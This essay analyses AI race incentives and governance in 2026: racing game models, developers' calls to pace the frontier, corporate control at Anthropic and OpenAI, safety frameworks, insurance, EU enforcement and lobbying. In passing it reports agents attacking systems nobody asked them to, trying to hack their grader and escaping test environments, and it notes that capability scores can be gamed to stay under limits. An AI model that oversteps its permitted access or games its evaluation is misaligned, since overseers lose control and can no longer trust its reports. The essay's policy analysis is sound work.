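The gap between 1.375 and 7 is wide because slowing down does little to prevent an accident when the rival keeps racing. If A slows down alone, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, but the chance of an accident falls only from 20% to 17%, since B will probably win and may cause the accident itself. If both slow down, the chance of an accident falls to 5% and neither becomes less likely to win.

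The size of the prize, V, matters only relative to the loss, L, so doubling both doesn't change what the companies should do. But suppose L is 2V and investors then come to believe the market is twice as large. L is now only as big as the new prize, and companies that could have slowed down together if they trusted each other will each do better by going fast, whatever the others do. Growth in a company's existing business has the opposite effect because it raises L.

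L counts only the company's own losses, not harm to outsiders. Even if an accident could wipe out a $1.5 trillion valuation, going fast would be the better choice for the company on these numbers if the prize were above about $1.1 trillion. The probabilities are invented, so the $1.1 trillion threshold is not an estimate for any real company.

### Safety that customers pay for

In this game, precautions bring in no sales, but real customers pay for some kinds of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models who would provide it. One company sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the price. The businesses can add their own safety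 training before they compete for customers.

Each accident costs the business that used the chatbot, so a safer chatbot lowers that business's costs and lets it take sales from the others. This leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because sales that one business takes from another add nothing to the total. With five businesses, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs that halve when safety data doubles, the formulas give a target for safety training about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit.

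The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety work helps every customer, but bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. If it has half the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and its data carry over only partly to each customer's task (an exponent of 0.5), it does a quarter of the safety work that would be best for the industry. Its customers make up the difference, so the chatbots end up just as safe, but five businesses each pay for work the provider could have done once.

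That result depends on customers suffering the harm, but if an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm would mostly fall on other people. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and in the main version of the economic model, the provider also loses no reputation and owes no damages when something goes wrong. The result is reassuring about chatbots that insult people or misstate a refund policy, but much less so about the accidents in the racing models.

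The second International AI Safety Report warns about external harm and about competition that pushes developers to spend less on testing and safeguards. The two problems add to each other, since a smaller L makes racing more attractive.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026 the developers themselves began to ask for limits.

| Date | Who | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic | An option for developers worldwide to slow down or pause together |
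| July 28 | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outside evaluators in every company, coordination among democracies, talks with China |
| September 29 | President Trump and six companies | A voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| November 30 | Amodei | A law with five parts, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself |
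| November 30 | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability |

SiliconANGLE (2026) described the June statement as a call for a globally coordinated agreement, but the statement said, more carefully, that it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or pausing. The employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for the means to "deliberately pace" AI research that AI carries out.

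Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adopted the letter's phrase and gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, then tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

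His "pacing" would let training continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The White House accord that followed was voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and asked for much less. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

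In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits that rise over time, with each developer showing that its safeguards are adequate before it passes a limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggest using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is how uncertain a model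 is about the next piece of text, so a lower number means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

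Developers can game test scores more easily to stay under a limit than to impress investors, because a bad score is much easier to produce than a good one. Companies that exchange these scores also learn how close their rivals are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this knowledge makes a race more dangerous unless the companies use it to agree to end the race.

### Slowing down alone or together

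Large commitments increase what a company stands to lose by slowing down alone. Suppose that a company which loses the race to a rival can't pay its bills, and so loses a further B. In the two-company game, this adds 0.285B to the gain from going fast against a careful rival and 0.24B against a fast one. If B is half of V, going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does until L reaches about 2.6V, compared with 1.375V without this loss. Caution is the better choice whatever the rival does only when L is above 11V. Both companies would still be better off if both were careful, but the commitments can make trust alone insufficient for a joint slowdown.

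Amodei's proposed wait would also cost a developer much less revenue than a delayed release, because it restricts the use of a new model in research and the developer could keep selling its models to customers. Over 60 to 90 days, Anthropic would owe about $12 to $18 billion for computing, but it would take in $11 to $17 billion at its third-quarter rate. If Anthropic waited alone, rivals might use the time to build something better, and customers who pay by use could leave at once. Those customers would have less reason to leave if every developer waited. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

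A joint slowdown has a financial cost too. OpenAI and Anthropic are both counting on rapid revenue growth. If that growth depends on much better models, a long enough slowdown would leave both companies with commitments to meet before the sales that were supposed to pay for them had arrived. They would therefore probably prefer short waits and limits that rise over time, which is what their leaders proposed.

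Anthropic has already slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

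The 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. This fits fairly well with the theory that a company will give up some of its lead for safety, but far more if its rivals must do the same. It also fits the 2013 result that a leader can use its lead to be more cautious. However, the evidence for the six-week delay is Amodei's own account, and outsiders cannot easily tell when the training would otherwise have begun.

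Amodei describes another way one company can influence the rest, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. In the terms of the game, a company with a reputation for recklessness then loses potential staff, so it gains less from going fast.

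In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea of Anthropic pulling other developers' standards up, but objects to the trade-off. Anthropic stays near the front to do this, which speeds up the race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, and if so, other developers copying them won't make up for the extra speed. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

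### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company shaping rules to suit itself. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took the requests as an admission that the developers don't trust themselves or each other. Political Wire quoted their column in *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) and added that perhaps the developers only want to keep out new competitors.

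Sacks's best evidence is that rules discussed alongside Anthropic's plan would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while the leading models use about 10²⁷ (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He had made the same objection in October to a draft bill from Anthropic, saying some of its ideas could be reasonable if they covered only true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

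A rough calculation supports his point. On chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10²⁷ costs about $1.4 billion. If the rules cost every company $5 million per model, they would add 36% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.4% to the cost of the larger. But this is a reason to raise the threshold to 10²⁷ operations, which would remove most of the burden on small companies without changing the rest of the plan.

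Other critics point to the timing of Anthropic's June statement and the company's position in the race. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the statement came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its IPO. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), said it was convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to have its rivals stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf adds in his newsletter that Amodei's worries were not strong enough to make him delay the IPO.

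In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted protection from competitors and the public would probably ask for nearly the opposite, a weak national standard that replaced state laws and made lawsuits harder. His position is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge, although the bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state laws.

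It is harder to rule out that developers favor the kind of slowdown that helps their own position. A waiting period for everyone tends to preserve the order of the race, while a ceiling on capability lets those behind catch up. Anthropic, which leads, proposed the wait, and OpenAI, which was behind it, proposed the ceiling. Musk, whose company trails both, also welcomed Amodei's September call. Each position suits the company that took it, but that doesn't prove self-interest was the reason, and both proposals could still make AI safer.

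Investors seem to expect Amodei's letter to neither hurt nor help Anthropic much in the near term. EconoTimes reports that the brokerage Wedbush doesn't expect it to materially change the company's revenue or its need for computing power. Anthropic therefore risks little by making the request, so the request alone is weak evidence of how much the company would sacrifice. Better evidence would be whether Anthropic still supports a bill after Congress raises the threshold for small developers and tightens the rules for large ones.

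### Why not simply agree?

American companies that agreed to slow down might break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, and an agreement to delay better models could look like one. Acting for a good cause may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

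The law generally allows competitors to lobby together for new rules, which gives developers an innocent reason to ask Congress for limits instead of announcing their own. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on such coordination as early as 2024.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter useful cooperation. The options he lists include testing each other's models (which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025), sharing accident reports, pooling computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Of these, the pause is the closest to a restriction on output. The government had guidelines until 2024 on which collaborations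 between competitors it would accept. Felstead wants new guidance and "safe harbours", meaning legal protection for defined kinds of cooperation.

Antitrust law also protects people, because without it developers could agree to stop competing on quality, save billions on research and keep their prices high. A law that let them coordinate tests and waiting periods, but not prices or customers, would remove much of the legal risk without allowing this.

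Companies would also need to know that their rivals were complying. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step toward this and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators invited in by a company cannot.

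In the two-company game, monitoring can reduce the penalty needed to deter racing. With L equal to V, going fast gains a company 0.045V if its rival is careful and 0.18V if its rival is fast. For a prize of $1 trillion, a penalty above $180 billion would deter a company from going fast, whatever it believed about its rival. If reliable evaluators convinced each company that the other was being careful, any penalty above $45 billion would be enough. Some penalty would still be needed, because a company gains by going fast even when its rival is careful.

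China is the hardest case, because an American law can't bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose best models are not far behind the American ones. Amodei says he rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and can protect that lead by restricting chip exports.

How long a lead would last depends on how often developers had to wait. Suppose American companies were seven months ahead and each wait delayed their next generation of models by 75 days. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would last almost three years with one generation a year, but would be gone within a year with three. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, because they would have fewer new American models and methods to learn from.

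The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that there was "Zero chance" of a slowdown and that, even leaving China aside, Musk would never agree to one. In September Musk endorsed an essay supporting one, which weakens that argument, but delaying a model would be much harder. An agreement with China would be harder still. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) draws on failed efforts to create a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. People knew what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it, and they are unlikely to join a similar body for AI that would make them share data and perhaps give up an advantage. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would require much less of either country than a limit on training.

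## What can hold a developer to caution when investors want growth

Rival states are unlikely to sign a treaty soon, and Congress has not yet passed the limits that developers asked for. For now, restraint has to come from people who already have some power over a developer. These are its directors, founders, staff and insurers, some of whom also own its shares, and the courts and regulators that can punish it.

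### A public duty that only shareholders can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that people benefit from it in the long run. Its directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

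Public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who want to be careful. If they turn down a profitable release, they can point to the public purpose and don't have to argue that caution will eventually pay. The status does much less to stop careless directors. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so someone injured by a model can't. In a listed company as large as Anthropic, shareholders need about $2 million of shares to sue. Delaware law accepts almost any balance that informed directors with no personal interest in the decision could reasonably choose. No court appears to have ordered a public benefit corporation to give up profit for its purpose.

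Delaware also requires these companies to report periodically on how they have served the people they affect. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had done so by May 2024, while Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios suggested that some investors might discount the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation. The $1.5 trillion valuation shows little sign of a large discount, so most buyers probably expected the company's duty to the public to cost them little, or thought caution would be good for business.

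### OpenAI's board and the week it lost

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. The charity's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. A cap this high did little to discourage ordinary commercial risks, but it removed some of the reward for gambling on an enormous success.

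On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. They had a lot of money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a deal for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the valuation earlier that year. Microsoft offered to match the pay of anyone who joined it, which made their threat believable. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had voted against him kept a seat.

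Loyalty and career concerns also mattered, but the sale gave even employees with no opinion of Altman a reason to join the threat. The board could legally dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running without its staff.

The episode is a less clear test of caution about AI. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who lost her seat, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Staff might have reacted differently if the directors had described a specific danger. Still, any future board that wants to stop a release over the chief executive's objection has to consider whether employees will follow it.

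Investors then pushed openly for a different structure. Under a March 2025 agreement, SoftBank could cut its investment in OpenAI from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. Because the condition was written into the deal, it is direct evidence of money changing a restraint. OpenAI's restructuring plan had called for the charity to give up control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities.

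OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general obtained two conditions that go further than Anthropic's duty to balance interests. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can also order the company to halt a release.

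There is no public record of the committee using that power. Nearly the same people sat on the two boards when the deal closed, so the Foundation's independence from the company was limited. If OpenAI's structure hurts its IPO price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. This is only a prediction, but OpenAI's need for outside money makes it reasonable.

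### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders in an ordinary company elect the directors, can remove them and can sue them. Anthropic gave most of the power to elect and remove directors to a trust. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can elect a majority of the board through a special share, Class T. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four current trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

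Anthropic's trustees can't block a model's release themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to give the chief executive an order or dismiss him. That could affect the company's course over a year, but it is a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust does get advance notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

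The trust can also choose a majority of the board, but its appointees have not always held one. Kingston, a business ethicist, notes that trust-appointed directors first became a majority on April 14, 2026. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. By loops' count, the board in early October had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by shareholders and one empty seat, and Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive. The trust had the right to fill the empty seat.

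The IPO gave Anthropic's seven founders a separate power over shareholder votes. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and seven stakes of that size would come to about 14%. But the founders together hold a single Class F share that gives them 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Holders of ordinary voting shares, including everyone who bought on the stock market, split the remaining 49.9%, so public investors can't outvote the founders even if they all vote the same way.

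The founders' power has limits. If most of them can't agree, the Class F share follows the split among ordinary voting shares, so outside investors could decide the question. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt by investors to replace them. The trust's share, unlike the founders', has no expiry date.

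Accounts of who can overrule the trust have changed. In 2023, an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance said a supermajority of shareholders could check the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then unpublished.

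Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters and no right to profits. If this reading is right, the structure protects Anthropic from impatient outside investors much better than it protects the public from Anthropic's own leaders. The founders and staff would be the people most committed to a model they had just built, and most of them also own ordinary shares.

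Even so, they would not necessarily side with growth. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Many employees passed up lower-risk careers elsewhere because they worry about AI, and some might support the trust in a dispute about safety. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff could defeat their board in 2023 only by threatening to leave. Neither the trust nor the board's safety and risk committee is publicly known to have stopped a release.

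### One founder or a rich parent

Musk controls 82% of the votes at SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares. Such founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, shares in such companies have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Investors therefore have little financial reason to insist on votes, although founders who can demand this control may have had better companies to begin with.

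A controlling founder can ignore shareholders who want a model released sooner, but also directors, staff or shareholders who want it released later. When Zuckerberg said he was willing to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, the remark mattered because investors cannot dismiss him. Anthropic differs from Meta and SpaceX because four of its seven founders have to agree and the trust chooses most of the board.

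Google has enough money to let its laboratory, Google DeepMind, move slowly, but it can also overrule the people who run it. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that the military would not use its technology. They then spent years asking for more legal independence, which Google refused, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security. The laboratory's staff had no legal means to hold Google to the 2014 promise.

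### Promises with a clause about rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards must come before it trains or releases a model. The developer writes the policy, decides whether it has complied and can change it. Over successive versions, Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves more freedom to respond to competitors.

| Framework | When the company would stop | What rivals' conduct changes |
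|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause training or release if safeguards for a more dangerous class of model are not ready | Restrictions could loosen in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Much the same | Safeguards could fall if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Delay if it leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant | No general promise to pause alone; separate recommendations for the whole industry |
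| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release of a model whose remaining risk is "high", and no further development if it is "critical" | No such clause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a "high" capability model without sufficient safeguards | Requirements could change if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

OpenAI's clause required it to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 version also promised public acknowledgement and a push for government action.

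Explaining the 2026 change to TIME, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The two-company game partly supports him, because slowing down alone did little in that game to prevent an accident. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models, welcomed some of the new reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually and never trigger an alarm because there was no fixed line.

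If every developer adopts a clause of this kind, each may lower its safeguards when another does, and the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to limits how far this could go, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether OpenAI kept that promise.

Anthropic's safety framework made the company add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, but did not make it wait until it could meet the security standard as earlier worded. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons, so it activated stricter protections, including filters on dangerous requests, before selling it. Eight days before the launch, however, the company had narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who might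 steal the model. Anthropic said this clarified what the standard was for.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was telling investors by October 2026 that most measures for pacing AI would have to apply to the whole industry, though it was willing to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for others. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the business plan that investors backed depends on the activity that a pause would restrict. Anthropic's six-week training delay shows that it will still accept short waits voluntarily.

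Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes it harder to treat the framework as mere publicity. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers can still revise a framework if they publish the new version with their reasons. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so embarrassment in court would probably hurt it more than the penalty.

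### Lawsuits after the harm

People injured by an AI product can sue its developer for negligence or for selling a defective product. Such lawsuits rarely stop a release, because they come after the injury, but they can change what the developer does next. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Other families also sued, and in November 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death. Regulators and newspapers were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for these changes.

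Courts can also impose large costs. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue for the year, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw any model it had trained.

Lawsuits are least effective against the largest dangers. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the victims have to show that the developer's carelessness contributed to the attack, which is harder when the attacker could have used any of several models. A developer also cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets.

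### When insurance makes a developer more careful

Compulsory insurance could give these claims some financial backing, but it could also make matters worse, because a developer whose insurer pays for its accidents has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout asks when an insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge risky customers more, make them bear part of each loss, inspect their safety practices and refuse to cover companies that don't meet a standard. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

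Insurance priced to match risk gives a developer a financial reason for caution, but the saving can be too small to change its decision. Take again the developer that could delay a model for $2 billion and so cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. The delay saves it $0.5 billion in expected losses of its own. Now suppose the law makes it insure $20 billion of harm to others, and the insurer sets the premium equal to the expected payout. The delay lowers the premium from $400 million to $200 million, which brings the total saving to only $0.7 billion, so the company still releases the model. The policy would have to cover $150 billion for the total saving to match the cost of the delay.

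With the insurance, a precaution that had the same effect on risk would still be worthwhile if it cost up to $200 million. The insurer could also require the longer test as a condition of cover. But if the insurer charged the same premium whatever the developer did, the insurance would give the developer no reason to be careful.

Trout finds that insurance has the most potential where other pressures are weak. Customers already punish a developer whose chatbot gives them bad advice, so insurance adds little there. It could add much more for rare catastrophes that hit outsiders, because developers may be unable to pay for the damage, racing for market share, and too optimistic about their products.

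Whether insurers realise that potential depends on how the market works. Trout proposes a narrow mandate with these features:

- It would cover catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, for a few major developers.
- A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together.
- A developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only itself.

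A single insurer may work better than several, because competing insurers can win customers by charging too little for the risk and may not pay for research that their rivals can use. In a mutual, each developer would help to pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to want the others inspected. Trout argues that the arrangement works best when the law makes the developer responsible without requiring victims to prove fault, and doesn't spread the blame over many companies. A broad insurance mandate with low coverage limits would be worse, because it could lead to superficial compliance and cheap policies for routine accidents.

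Trout's evidence comes from other industries, including nuclear power, where insurers have both succeeded and failed at reducing harm. The four or five AI developers in a mutual insurer could also agree on lenient inspections, especially if they all wanted to release quickly. And insurers would have to price an event with no record of past claims.

The insurance market has not moved towards Trout's proposal on its own. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide. In November it reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary company policies. No insurer is publicly known to have delayed a frontier model.

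### Europe's fines and its power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act lets a regulator act before anyone is harmed. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

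The law bases the maximum fine on revenue in the preceding financial year, which favours a company that is growing quickly. For a decision in 2026, Anthropic could owe at most 3% of its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, or $138 million. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned that much in about 18 hours. For a decision in 2027, the maximum will be about $1.5 billion, or eight days of revenue, if fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's. A company that cared only about money could therefore prefer the certainty of the maximum fine to a month's delay that cost it $2 billion in sales.

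The cap is higher for a developer with a large parent if the Commission counts the whole group's revenue. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so its cap would be around $12 billion, even though most of that revenue has little to do with selling AI models.

If a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU, losing that market would cost it about $3.4 billion a quarter, and the loss would exceed the $1.5 billion fine in about six weeks. The Commission's power to restrict a model is therefore a stronger restraint than the fine, provided the Commission is willing to take a popular product away from European businesses.

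The Commission has not yet used either power against a frontier developer. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the Commission could act on a model once it was for sale but would have less power over dangerous work inside a laboratory.

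### Money spent on the rules

Developers and their investors also pay to influence the laws that would restrain them. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single national standard over a patchwork of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's law on frontier models. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

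Anthropic spent money on the other side in the same month, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. So some AI money in politics goes to supporters of regulation, although Anthropic also has an interest in which safeguards become law.

The three sums total $210 million, about 0.03% of the capital expenditure that the four largest technology companies expect in 2026. If political spending had even a small chance of preventing a rule that would delay several models by a month, it would be a very good investment, which is a reason to expect more of it. But this doesn't show that past spending changed any particular law, since candidates with industry support may have held the same views anyway.

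A company can influence a law more directly by drafting it. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". David Sacks, by contrast, attacked the draft for covering companies well below the frontier.

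The bill's test for blocking a model matters more than either complaint. The government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the example of the delayed model, a month's testing was well worth it for society, though it removed only a 1% chance of an accident. A judge would be unlikely to call a 1% chance imminent, so the government probably could not have blocked a model that merely needed more testing.

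A high standard of proof also protects a developer from officials who want to punish it for political reasons, and Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Amodei's November outline, which would let the government block risky training, went further than the October bill. The advocates' criticism may have contributed to that change, or Anthropic may have planned to ask for more all along.
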